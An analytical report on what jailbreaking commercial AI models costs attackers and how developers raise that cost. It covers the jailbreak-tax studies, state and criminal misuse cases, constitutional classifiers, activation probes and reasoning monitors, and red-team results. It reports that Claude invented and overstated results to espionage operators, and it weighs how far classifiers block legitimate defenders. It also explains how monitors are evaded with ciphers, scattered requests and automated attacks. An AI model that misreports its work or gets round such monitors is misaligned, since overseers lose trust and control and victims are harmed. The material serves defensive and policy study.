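Suppose an open-weight model costs $200 to run for a whole operation. If it does the job as well as the best commercial model, a jailbreak of the commercial model is worth at most $200 to the attacker. A fraudster who needs plausible emails is probably in this position, because many models can write them. If the commercial model would earn the attacker $5,000 more, perhaps because it can break into systems that the open-weight model can't, the limit rises to $5,200.

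Now suppose a rival company sells an equally capable model that costs $206 to jailbreak, which is FAR.AI's estimate for a first cyber jailbreak of Grok 4.5. The attacker has no reason to pay more to jailbreak the better-guarded model, so they will use the rival's, and the first developer's safeguards will do little to prevent the crime.

If the rival then repairs its model so that no affordable jailbreak remains, the attacker has to fall back on the open-weight model or pay up to $5,200 for the guarded one. The limit rises because good protection has removed the cheap alternatives. The attacker is worse off, but each developer now faces attackers willing to spend more. A new open-weight model that matched the commercial ones would bring the limit back down to $200, and this attacker could then ignore the developers' safeguards, however strong.

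### How much ability survives a jailbreak

A jailbreak is also worth less if the model gives worse answers afterwards. Researchers call this loss the jailbreak tax:

jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) / normal accuracy

*The Jailbreak Tax* tested eight kinds of jailbreak on Llama models that had been trained or instructed to refuse questions about mathematics and biology. It compared the accuracy of the jailbroken models' answers, excluding refusals, with that of the original model. The most damaging jailbreak cut accuracy in mathematics by 92%. Jailbreaks that often got past refusals didn't necessarily produce accurate answers, and a Llama model with 405 billion parameters lost about as much accuracy as the smaller ones.

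The loss in capability was much smaller for the strongest models in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, a study by Anthropic researchers. Most of its jailbreaks came from experienced testers who had attacked real safeguards, and 19 of the 28 used ciphers to disguise the request. The researchers tested the models on harmless multiple-choice questions from five collections. They tried ten ways of asking for each combination of jailbreak, model and collection, and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would.

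The table averages the published scores over the five collections.

| Claude model | Accuracy without a jailbreak | Average accuracy with a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 61.2% | 40.8% |
| Sonnet 4 | 67.9% | 51.9% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 70.2% | 57.3% |
| Opus 4.5 | 77.6% | 68.4% |
| Opus 4.6 | 77.8% | 68.8% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 83.6% | 76.5% |

The study averages the proportional losses in accuracy, which gives 33.1% for Haiku 4.5 and 7.7% for Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking. Stronger models lose less partly because they can read complicated ciphers. A model that can't decode a question is unlikely to answer it correctly, and Opus 4.5 decoded several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not.

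In the table, a jailbroken Opus 4.5 scored about as well as Sonnet 4 without a jailbreak. An attacker with free use of a model as good as Sonnet 4 would therefore gain little from an average jailbreak of Opus 4.5, at least on questions like these.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because the 2026 study didn't test attacks that use a language model to rewrite the prompt, which reduced accuracy the most in the 2025 study. The 2026 study does show that an attacker targeting a strong model can choose methods that reduce its accuracy only slightly.

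Some of those methods would not get past a real service's classifiers. The researchers tested this with 25 harmful biology prompts on three models. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack, evaded Anthropic's classifiers on 92% to 100% of the prompts and reduced the model's accuracy on the harmless questions by less than 5%. One complicated cipher evaded the classifiers on 52% to 92% of the prompts but reduced accuracy by about a third. Most of the other jailbreaks rarely got through.

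Jailbreaks may reduce performance more on longer tasks. In a preliminary test, the researchers gave 30 open-ended biology tasks to a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training, which could use tools and delegate work. Nine jailbreaks reduced its score by 40% on average, compared with 8% to 15% on the multiple-choice questions. When a jailbreak used a cipher, the researchers told the model to do all its work in that cipher, because a monitor would detect plain text, but the model only partly complied. A better-designed attack might reduce the score less.

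A small drop in accuracy can matter more over a long job. If a jailbreak lowers the chance of getting each step right from 99% to 97%, the chance of completing 20 steps without an error falls from 82% to 54%. The researchers suggest that errors compound this way, but they did not test it.

If a 40% loss reduced earnings by the same share, the imaginary fraudster would take $30 per shop instead of $50 and have $15 left after the other costs. The other imaginary attacker's expected income from the large company would fall from $50,000 to $30,000, leaving less than $5,000 after costs. That attacker would gain far more from a jailbreak that preserved the model's abilities than from one that cost $297 less.

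### What criminals and states have done

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) gives the most detailed account of how a state group divided such work between people and a model. In mid-September 2025 the company detected an operation that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

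The operators got past Claude's refusals by lying about who they were and what the work was for, which required no expensive search. They also had to build the software that ran the operation. Most of their tools were ordinary open-source security programs, so their own development work was mainly connecting Claude to them.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, the model spent one to four hours finding a flaw, writing an exploit and using it, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In another, it spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, which took five to twenty minutes of a person's attention. If those estimates are right, the group saved much more labour by automating the rest of the operation than it could have saved with any easier jailbreak.

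Claude also overstated its results and sometimes invented them. It claimed to have passwords that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery, so the operators had to check everything. Carlini and colleagues had argued that such errors matter little to criminals, because an attack that fails 10% of the time loses only 10% of its value. That seems right for a fraudster with thousands of interchangeable victims, but a spy with 30 chosen targets can't easily replace one, and a failed login may alert the victim.

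The group's persistence eventually led to its detection. Anthropic closed the accounts it found over the next ten days and notified affected organisations. A criminal might fear arrest at that point, while a state group probably worries more about losing access and exposing its methods.

Several security experts doubted the account. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* reports that Daniel Card called it a marketing stunt and that Kevin Beaumont criticised Anthropic for publishing no indicators of compromise, the digital traces defenders could use to look for the same attackers. According to The Stack, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a US senator that people who wanted "regulatory capture" were playing him. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* quotes Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, as refusing to believe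 that attackers could get models to do things nobody else could.

Beaumont's criticism is the most serious, because without technical evidence outsiders can't check the claim that the model did 80% to 90% of the work. A marketing motive is plausible, but the report also reveals that Claude helped spies and misled them about its results, which is bad publicity. Tentler's doubt carries less weight if a lie was enough to get Claude to comply. Carlini and colleagues also needed only a false explanation, though for a much milder task.

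Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) answers part of the criticism by including indicators of compromise. It covers December 2025 to August 2026 and describes a Russian espionage group, GTG-20006, that targeted more than 20 organisations, many connected to Ukraine. Microsoft had already published a report on one of the group's methods, which used hotel Wi-Fi to deliver malware. Microsoft's report supports Anthropic's account of the attack, but not necessarily its account of what the AI did.

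GTG-20006 used AI to monitor whether security products detected its malware. When they did, AI agents changed and rebuilt the malware until it went undetected again. Previously, whenever defenders learned to recognise a tool, such groups needed people to write a new one. Automation reduces that work, even if the cost of a jailbreak stays the same.

Criminals have combined several of the substitutes in the table. Anthropic attributes one set of thefts to suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. The attackers stole a victim's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. One operator downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and used a conventional scanning program to search them for passwords and other credentials. Because the program was conventional, the case doesn't show that a language model made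 the search affordable, though it otherwise looks like the mass search of obscure software that Carlini and colleagues predicted.

Anthropic concludes that attackers no longer need to be sophisticated to carry out sophisticated attacks. CyberScoop reports the same conclusion and mentions another of Anthropic's cases, in which Chinese undergraduates ran an operation that produced exploits. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they can't be used to estimate how common such attackers are.

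A broader sample is the 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds of them used AI to make offensive tools such as malware, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). This sample leaves out everyone Anthropic failed to catch. It also counts misuse rather than jailbreaks, and some of these users may never have met a refusal, because attackers can ask for much of the same code as legitimate programmers.

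Some evidence from outside Anthropic comes from Google Threat Intelligence Group. Its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes malware, already used against real victims, that relies on AI to change its behaviour while it runs. If such malware calls a commercial model from every infected computer, its owner needs a jailbreak that keeps working, because one fix by the model's developer could disable every copy. By May 2026, the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) was describing attackers' use of generative models as "industrial-scale".

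The attackers described in Anthropic's 2026 report used the company's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The only misuse Anthropic found of its more capable Fable and Mythos-class models was one case of illicit distillation, which means training another model on their answers. This is consistent with attackers settling for an adequate model that is easier to misuse when the best ones are well guarded. But the stronger models were available for only part of the period the report covers, and the most skilled attackers may have used them without being detected.

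## How model developers raise the attacker's cost

Each of a developer's safeguards raises a different part of the attacker's cost. Refusal training and classifiers make working jailbreaks rarer, so the attacker has to test more candidates to find one. Rate limits slow down this testing, and account bans make each failed attempt riskier. When the developer quickly fixes the jailbreaks that work, the attacker has to keep finding new ones.

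| Measure | What it reads | What the attacker pays more for | What it costs the developer and ordinary users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | The whole conversation | Failed candidates | Little computation per request, some needless refusals |
| Input and output classifiers | The user's messages, the answer, or both | Failed candidates, and worse answers from disguised requests | A second model's computation, some blocked harmless requests |
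| Reasoning monitors | The conversation, or the model's hidden reasoning | Failed candidates | More computation than a simple classifier, some blocked harmless requests |
| Activation probes | Numbers inside the model as it writes | Failed candidates | Almost no computation, some blocked harmless requests |
| Rate limits and account bans | The number of requests and the account's history | Time, new accounts and the risk of getting caught | Reviewers' time, some innocent users restricted |
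| Repair | Jailbreaks that testers report or monitoring detects | Replacement jailbreaks | Engineers' time, and perhaps more blocked requests |

### Refusal training

Refusal training adds little computation to a request because the same model answers and refuses. To change what the model refuses, engineers have to change the training examples, train the model again and measure the result, whereas with a classifier they can adjust a threshold.

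OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives an example of the trade-off. GPT-5.6 Sol refused about 1% of harmless biology prompts in OpenAI's tests, compared with 8% for GPT-5.5 and 30% for GPT-5.4. But it gave unsafe answers to 5.7% of the most dangerous biology prompts, up from 4.2% for GPT-5.5. These figures are for the model alone, before any classifier checks its answers.

For some security requests, trained refusals account for nearly all the blocking. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* reports that the public version of GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of a set of sensitive tasks, such as developing exploit chains. When OpenAI removed the extra system-level safeguards, the same model completed only 2.0%, while a version trained for security work completed 95%. The figures come from OpenAI and measure what a security professional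 can get done, not how well the refusals resist a jailbreak.

Timm and colleagues recommend training models to put the developer's instructions above the user's, so that a user can't disable safety behaviour or authorise forbidden content. They also recommend training models to reason about conflicting instructions before acting.

### The first Constitutional Classifiers

A classifier learns from examples of what to block and what to allow. Anthropic generates these examples from a list of rules, which it calls a constitution. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, whose rules forbade subjects such as acquiring restricted chemicals and permitted others, such as high-school chemistry. A language model wrote requests and answers on each subject, and software then translated, reworded and disguised them to add variety. To cover a new threat,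 the developer can add a rule and generate more examples.

The system used an input classifier and an output classifier. After each token, the output classifier estimated whether the complete answer would be harmful, so the service could stop an answer partway through.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. They had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The researchers estimate from usage logs that participants spent about 4,720 hours, with a plausible range of 3,242 to 7,417. Nobody got all ten answers with even half an unguarded model's detail, and nobody got more than six with a similar level of detail.

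One report looked like a universal jailbreak at first, but the cause was a software error that let through up to 128 tokens of an answer after the output classifier had correctly flagged it.

The prototype also refused far too many harmless requests for everyday use, so Anthropic built a more practical version and tested it with automated attacks. This version refused more than 95% of them, compared with 14% without classifiers. Kumari reports the same result as a fall in the attack success rate from 86% to 4.4%. The new version increased refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about one request in 260, and added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model. It faced only automated tests, so the 2025 result of withstanding thousands of hours of human attack applies only to the prototype.

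### The 2026 version

Further testing showed that attackers could evade this design by scattering a forbidden request through harmless-looking text, or by getting the model to disguise its answer so that the output classifier didn't recognise it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured how much accuracy the model lost under such attacks. On difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally but 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another. Classifiers that force attackers to use such disguises can therefore increase the jailbreak tax even when they fail to block the request. The difference between the two attack scores suggests that a better disguise would reduce accuracy less.

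The researchers replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it. An answer in code words may look harmless by itself but suspicious when read with the message that set up the code. The change increased the computation needed for classification by about 50%, because a larger model now had to read the answers.

They reduced the cost with a two-stage cascade, in which a small classifier reads everything and passes suspicious exchanges to a larger one. The small classifier can be oversensitive because it only triggers a second check. Suppose that running the large classifier on all traffic costs 1 unit. The small one costs about a third as much, and it passed on about 10% of traffic, so the cascade costs

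1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43

The final version replaces the small classifier with an activation probe. As a model processes each token, it produces thousands of internal numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight learned in training, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability of harm:

probability of harm = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ (sigma) is a function that converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. In training, the probe averages its scores over 16 tokens, so one unusual word is less likely to trigger it.

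Training a probe is harder than this formula suggests, because each example has one label for the whole exchange. Two conversations might start with the same chemistry question, with only one going on to discuss a weapon. Ordinary training would lead the probe to give the shared opening a 50% chance of harm. Cunningham and colleagues instead gave the most weight to the points where the probe rated harm most likely, so it could treat the opening as harmless and react only when the conversation turned to the weapon.

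The probe needs little compute because it reuses numbers the model has already calculated. A probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs an estimated 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier. In the final system, the probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the large classifier, for a total of about 0.055 units of compute, roughly an eighth of what the cascade used. However, an attack the probe misses never reaches the classifier.

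### How well the 2026 version held up

Paid testers again looked for a universal jailbreak, this time with eight questions about the same kinds of weapons. An attack succeeded on a question if the answer covered at least half as many points on a checklist as an unguarded model's answer. The researchers call an attack a "high-risk vulnerability" if it succeeded on more than five of the eight.

| System | Computation relative to the 2025 design | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per million attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
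|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, rebuilt | 100% | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Final version with probe | 3.5% | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version. They averaged about 114 attempts an hour, so they probably used software to send many of them. The one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find, which is $1,200 of labour at the earlier rate of $40 an hour. But an attacker can't know in advance that they will be the one to find it, and all the testers' time would have cost about $69,000.

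No attack on the final version got answers to all eight questions, so Cunningham and colleagues report no universal jailbreak. FAR.AI's threshold is lower, at 75%, so an attack that gets answers to six of eight questions just meets it. Eight questions are too few, though, to show that the attack would do as well on others.

The savings in computation are much better established than the improvement in security over the cascade. If the final version were as vulnerable as the cascade, testers would have had about a 48% chance of finding at most one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. There is stronger evidence that the three newer systems are more secure than the old one. Testers found eight high-risk vulnerabilities in them combined, and would have found about 19 at the old system's rate. Part of that difference could come from changes the researchers made to the questions and rewards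 between tests.

The bounty program missed some universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade. Experts outside the program found them, but they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

The final version rarely blocks ordinary users' requests. When Anthropic ran it on real traffic in December 2025, it flagged 0.05% of requests, or one in 2,000. Some of those requests may have been harmful, so the share of harmless requests blocked could be lower. The paper compares this figure with the original system's 0.38%, but the rebuilt 2025 design refused only 0.073%, so the improvement from the new design itself is smaller. The probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did, so a working biologist would probably see more refusals than a novelist.

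If the rebuilt 2025 design used about as much computation as the original, the final version would add less than 1% to the cost of running the model, so a developer could hardly reject it as too expensive. But these classifiers covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, not cyberattacks, where harmful and legitimate requests are much harder to tell apart.

### Monitors that reason

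The term "reasoning monitor" can mean a monitor that reasons about a conversation before it decides, or one that reads the target model's own reasoning. OpenAI uses the first kind for GPT-5.6. A quick classifier checks whether a conversation concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If so, a second model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoner, compares the content with a list of threats and blocks anything in a high-risk category. Reasoning takes more computation than producing a single score, so it makes sense to run the reasoner only on conversations the classifier has flagged.

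In OpenAI's tests on deliberately difficult examples, this system caught 94.8% of high-risk activity in biology but only 80.6% in cybersecurity. An attacker would also have to get past the model's trained refusals.

GPT-5.6 Sol also has activation classifiers, which monitor the model's internal signals while it answers. If the signals suggest that harmful content is coming, the service pauses the answer while a separate check decides whether to continue. After a false alarm, the user still gets the answer, with a short delay. OpenAI says its cyber safeguards for Sol block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for earlier models. It acknowledges that they also hinder legitimate users, who can retry a blocked request on a less capable model.

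Timm and colleagues recommend the second kind of monitor, which reads the target model's hidden reasoning. A jailbreak may make the model encode its answer while its reasoning still describes the dangerous content in plain words. The model doesn't have to follow the user's style instructions when it reasons, so an attacker may find the reasoning harder to disguise than the answer.

### Why two filters can be little better than one

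Suppose two filters each miss 10% of attacks. If their mistakes are independent, both miss 10% of 10%, or 1%. An attacker who needed an average of 10 tries to get past one filter would need an average of 100 to get past both.

Similar filters tend to miss the same attacks. If p is the share that each filter misses and ρ (rho) is the correlation between their mistakes, then

share that both miss = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

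| Correlation between mistakes | Attacks that both filters miss | Average tries per success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 100 |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 36 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 18 |
| 1 | 10% | 10 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the second filter less than doubles the attacker's work. If either filter can block a request, the second one may also add false positives. Two filters that each block 0.1% of harmless requests could together block almost 0.2%.

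Developers therefore try to combine safeguards that make different mistakes. OpenAI trains its model's biology refusals separately from its classifiers to "decorrelate" them. Cunningham and colleagues found that an activation probe and a text classifier made more independent errors than two text classifiers did. The pairing also stopped more attacks in a test on about 7,000 recorded exchanges. Those attacks were recorded earlier, so nobody had designed them to beat this pair.

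Anthropic's final system combines the outputs of the probe and the classifier into one score, with weights of 0.55 and 0.45. A request can go through if one output weakly suggests harm but the other strongly indicates that the request is harmless. This avoids some of the false positives that would occur if either could block a request alone.

### Rate limits and account bans

A rate limit caps how many requests an account can send in a given period. It costs almost nothing to run because it doesn't assess the content of requests, but it also slows down legitimate customers with a lot of work to do. An attacker who needs 100 tries and can make only ten an hour has to wait ten hours. The attacker's computing bill stays the same unless they open more accounts to save time.

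Bans can raise the attacker's cost much more. The earlier attack works 1% of the time and costs $0.02 a try, so an average success costs $2. If the developer closes an account after ten failed tries, each account gives the attacker about a 9.6% chance of success, and the attacker needs an average of 10.5 accounts. At a hypothetical price of $20 per account, the average cost rises about a hundredfold, to $211, even though the model is no better at refusing.

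This works only if the developer notices the failed attempts and can easily tell them apart from legitimate work. OpenAI sends accounts that cross a risk threshold to deeper automated review, and sometimes to a human reviewer. It may act on repeated attempts at some tasks, such as chaining exploits. An attacker who has bought a working jailbreak may make too few failed attempts to attract attention.

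OpenAI can respond by watching an account more closely, blocking more of its requests, restricting its access to dangerous abilities, or closing it. The company admits that these measures are imprecise in dual-use security work. A business that serves many people through one account can label each person's requests with an identifier, so that OpenAI can restrict the attacker without cutting off everyone else.

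### Repairing a jailbreak

If 500 people copy a jailbreak from a forum, one repair can stop all of them. Most will have to wait for somebody to post a replacement because they don't know how to make their own.

After a developer repairs a jailbreak, an attacker with automated search software only has to run the search again. If a jailbreak costs $300 to replace and lasts 30 days before the developer repairs it, the attacker spends $10 a day. If automation cuts the replacement cost to $3, the developer would have to repair each jailbreak within about seven hours to keep the attacker's spending at $10 a day.

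Developers can raise the attacker's cost more by fixing the underlying weakness than by blocking only the exact wording that someone reported. In the earlier example, one candidate in 200 worked and the search cost $127.50 before the duplicate factor. If a repair stops nine in ten of the working candidates, one in 2,000 will still work and the next search will cost $1,275. If it blocks only the reported wording, the next search will cost about the same as the last one.

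Timm and colleagues expected exact copies of public jailbreaks to work less well because developers patch the ones that circulate widely, so they wrote new versions based on the same ideas. They recommend that developers likewise turn each newly discovered jailbreak into a reusable template and test it in combination with others. A broad patch may also block harmless requests more often, so developers have to recheck for false positives after each one.

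OpenAI also runs automated searches to find weaknesses before attackers do. For GPT-5.6, it used computation equivalent to more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a type of Nvidia graphics processor. At the $1 an hour assumed earlier, that would cost more than $700,000. OpenAI tested its best universal jailbreak on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks for AI agents. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the tasks, compared with 83.6% without a jailbreak, so the jailbreak tax was almost zero. The jailbroken model solved 10.0% with the original safeguards on and none after further repairs.

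That 0% shows that the repair worked against one jailbreak OpenAI had found, but not how much another search would cost.

### How long experts take

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) poses as an attacker and records how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. The experts needed 10 minutes to jailbreak the earlier system on questions about biological misuse, using a publicly known weakness. The later system took them more than seven hours and required a new attack.

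This is roughly a 40-fold increase. At $40 an hour, though, the labour cost rises only from about $7 to $280, and a criminal who expects to make $50,000 could afford even several times that rate. Finding someone with the skill is the greater obstacle. UK AISI expects a novice to take far longer.

The comparison covers only two systems in one of the best-defended domains, so it doesn't establish a general trend. UK AISI found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested, and some recent systems still failed against basic, widely available attacks. The same model was often much easier to jailbreak on subjects other than biological misuse. Open-weight models had improved less, partly because a developer can't fix copies that other people are running.

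More capable models weren't reliably harder to jailbreak. UK AISI compared models' scores on a science exam with their resistance to attacks from a public contest, and the scores explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance. Panfilov and colleagues found a much stronger relationship, but they used automated attackers and mostly measured the model itself. UK AISI attributes the differences in resistance mainly to how much effort companies had put into building and testing their safeguards.

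It argues that imperfect safeguards can still give defenders time. If a new ability stays expensive to misuse for some months after developers discover it, defenders can use those months to repair software and prepare. The length of this period depends partly on how soon other developers release models with the same ability and weaker safeguards.

### Two results for GPT-5.6

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, but UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of its testing, according to OpenAI's system card. UK AISI had published no separate account by late October, but OpenAI has little reason to invent a failure of its safeguards.

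The experts often needed only hours to jailbreak a model. Some of their jailbreaks worked throughout long tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, and seemed to leave the model's abilities intact.

The two results are compatible because the tests differed considerably. FAR.AI used only fixed attacks, while UK AISI could study each failure and change its approach. FAR.AI asked for text answers in a chat, but UK AISI also tested whether a jailbroken model could complete long tasks as an agent. FAR.AI's combinations might not have included an attack suited to long tasks.

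UK AISI also had help that an outside attacker wouldn't get. OpenAI let the institute's experts read the safety reasoner's reasoning and the exact wording of its policies, and told them immediately how the classifiers labelled each attempt. An ordinary attacker may see only that an attempt failed and have to guess which safeguard stopped it. In an earlier test of biological safeguards, OpenAI also turned off some protections and enforcement for UK AISI. Experts who don't risk losing their accounts can make far more attempts.

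The timing may matter too. OpenAI fixed the specific jailbreaks that UK AISI reported before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI tested the model after the release, in the week of 13 July, so some weaknesses that UK AISI found may no longer have existed.

Inside access makes jailbreaking faster, but an attacker may not need it. In February 2026, UK AISI announced its automated attack, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, as a way to generate universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The attack evaded Anthropic's classifiers in the study of jailbroken Claude models. FAR.AI's test didn't include it.

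A skilled team with only ordinary accounts would probably need longer than UK AISI's experts did, but neither test measured how much longer or what the lost accounts would cost. UK AISI expects further testing to find similar jailbreaks.

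## Dual-use security work, the Fable 5 withdrawal and severity ratings

People who defend computers make the same requests as people who attack them, so a developer that blocks every request about breaking into computers also blocks the defenders. Companies hire penetration testers to break into their networks before criminals do. These testers look for a flaw, write code that exploits it and move from one machine to the next, just as an intruder would. Unlike an intruder, they have the company's permission, but a classifier usually can't check that.

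Blocking defenders' requests can also make people less safe. If a model refuses to help them look for flaws in a hospital's software, an attacker with a different tool may find those flaws first. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) therefore tells developers to weigh the benefits to defenders as well as the risks. The Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

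### Four categories of security request

Anthropic trains the classifiers for Claude Fable 5 to sort security requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware and other malware, sabotage of power or water systems, hiding from security software, moving stolen data out of a network | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find | Block, until Anthropic can better limit access to known good actors |
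| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, gathering public information, finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, but still block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches, analysing logs, taking malware apart to study it | Allow, and treat a block as a probable mistake |

Anthropic can also let a prompt through and monitor it, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*.

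Even the prohibited category includes some legitimate work. Security teams regularly test whether their software detects disguised programs or suspicious data transfers. Anthropic still blocks requests for help with this work because it thinks attackers gain far more from that help than defenders do.

The hardest distinction to draw is between finding obvious flaws and finding flaws that only a top expert would notice. A request to check code for security problems reads the same in both cases, so a classifier that receives only the request can't separate them. The distinction also changes over time, because a flaw that only Fable can find today becomes low-risk once other widely available models can find it. Anthropic is stricter about exploits and blocks their automatic generation, since attackers can build them from public reports of flaws or by studying the patches.

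These classifiers don't cover fraud without malware, cheating in games, or theft from cryptocurrency wallets, although Anthropic has separate classifiers for some excluded topics. The imaginary fraudster who cheated small shops might therefore never trigger a cyber classifier.

### What a wider margin costs

A wider safety margin blocks more harmless requests so that fewer attacks get through. Suppose a service receives 100,000 security requests a day, 1,000 from attackers and 99,000 from people doing legitimate work. The error rates in this table are invented.

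| Margin | Attacks missed | Legitimate requests blocked | Share of blocked requests that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 100 (10%) | 990 (1%) | 48% |
| Wide | 30 (3%) | 4,950 (5%) | 16% |
| Very wide | 10 (1%) | 19,800 (20%) | 5% |

Moving from the narrow margin to the wide one stops 70 more attacks and blocks 3,960 more legitimate requests, or about 57 for each attack. Moving from the wide margin to the very wide one stops 20 more attacks and blocks another 14,850 legitimate requests, or about 743 for each attack. If a needless block wastes $2 of a defender's time, stopping one more attack costs about $113 in the first step and $1,485 in the second. The very wide margin makes sense if a missed attack does $10,000 of damage, but not if it does $500.

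Cheap automation makes this trade worse for the developer. If every try were independent, the very wide margin would raise the attacker's average number of tries per success from 10 to 100. At $0.02 a try, the average cost of a success would rise from $0.20 to $2, while the service would block twenty times as many legitimate requests. The extra tries hinder the attacker much more if the developer notices them and closes the account.

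A margin also limits what a weak jailbreak can reach. Suppose the classifier gives each request a harm score from 0 to 100. Low-risk dual use starts at 30, high-risk dual use at 50 and prohibited use at 80. A jailbreak disguises the request, which lowers its score by some amount d, so the request gets through if

true score − d < blocking threshold

If the classifier blocks every request that scores 50 or higher, a jailbreak has to lower the score by just over 30 points to get prohibited requests through. If the classifier blocks every request that scores 30 or higher, the jailbreak has to lower the score by just over 50 points. At that lower threshold, a jailbreak that lowers scores by 15 points would work only on requests that originally scored below 45, all of which are low-risk or benign.

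Anthropic calls this last kind of jailbreak minor. It distinguishes minor jailbreaks from narrow harmful ones, which unlock one dangerous behaviour, and from universal ones, which unlock a class of them.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general release. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive security work.

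Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's account of what happened next. Researchers at Amazon prompted Fable 5 past its safeguards, and it identified several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The US government learned of Amazon's report and on 12 June applied export controls to both models, which required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using them, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

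Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the evidence with the government, Amazon and others. The government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations on 26 June and lifted the export controls on 30 June. Fable 5 came back the next day, 19 days after the directive.

Fable 5 returned with a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. The company adds that in a very small fraction of cases the model may still give information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. The 99% figure applies only to that technique, so it is weak evidence about variations. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

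The government evidently thought the report serious enough to restrict two models three days after their release. Anthropic doesn't give the government's reasons, but says that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. This is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's view, and strong safeguards can still have a dangerous gap.

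Anthropic considers the jailbreak minor. In its tests, weaker models such as GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 and its own Claude Opus 4.8 found the same flaws. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the same demonstration of the exploit. In its view, Amazon's technique got into the safety margin and unlocked routine defensive work, but none of the abilities that make Mythos 5 dangerous.

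This is good evidence if the comparison was fair, but Anthropic doesn't say how many tries each model had or whether the testers pointed it to the right piece of code, which would make a flaw much easier to find. The comparison also covers only what Amazon found, and a government might reasonably worry about what else the same technique could find. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in getting its models back on sale.

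Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety research programme MATS, and Adam Gleave, who heads FAR.AI, also cite the case in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026) as an example of how even limited jailbreaks can be dangerous. They call it an "alleged narrow cyber jailbreak". But their example shows that a narrow jailbreak can have large political consequences, not that it would have helped an attacker.

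If Anthropic is right that other models could find the same flaws, the new classifier added little security. Blocked requests still go to Opus 4.8, one of those models, so an attacker might get the answer there unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards prevent it. The classifier also produces more false positives for ordinary programmers.

### Anthropic's severity scale

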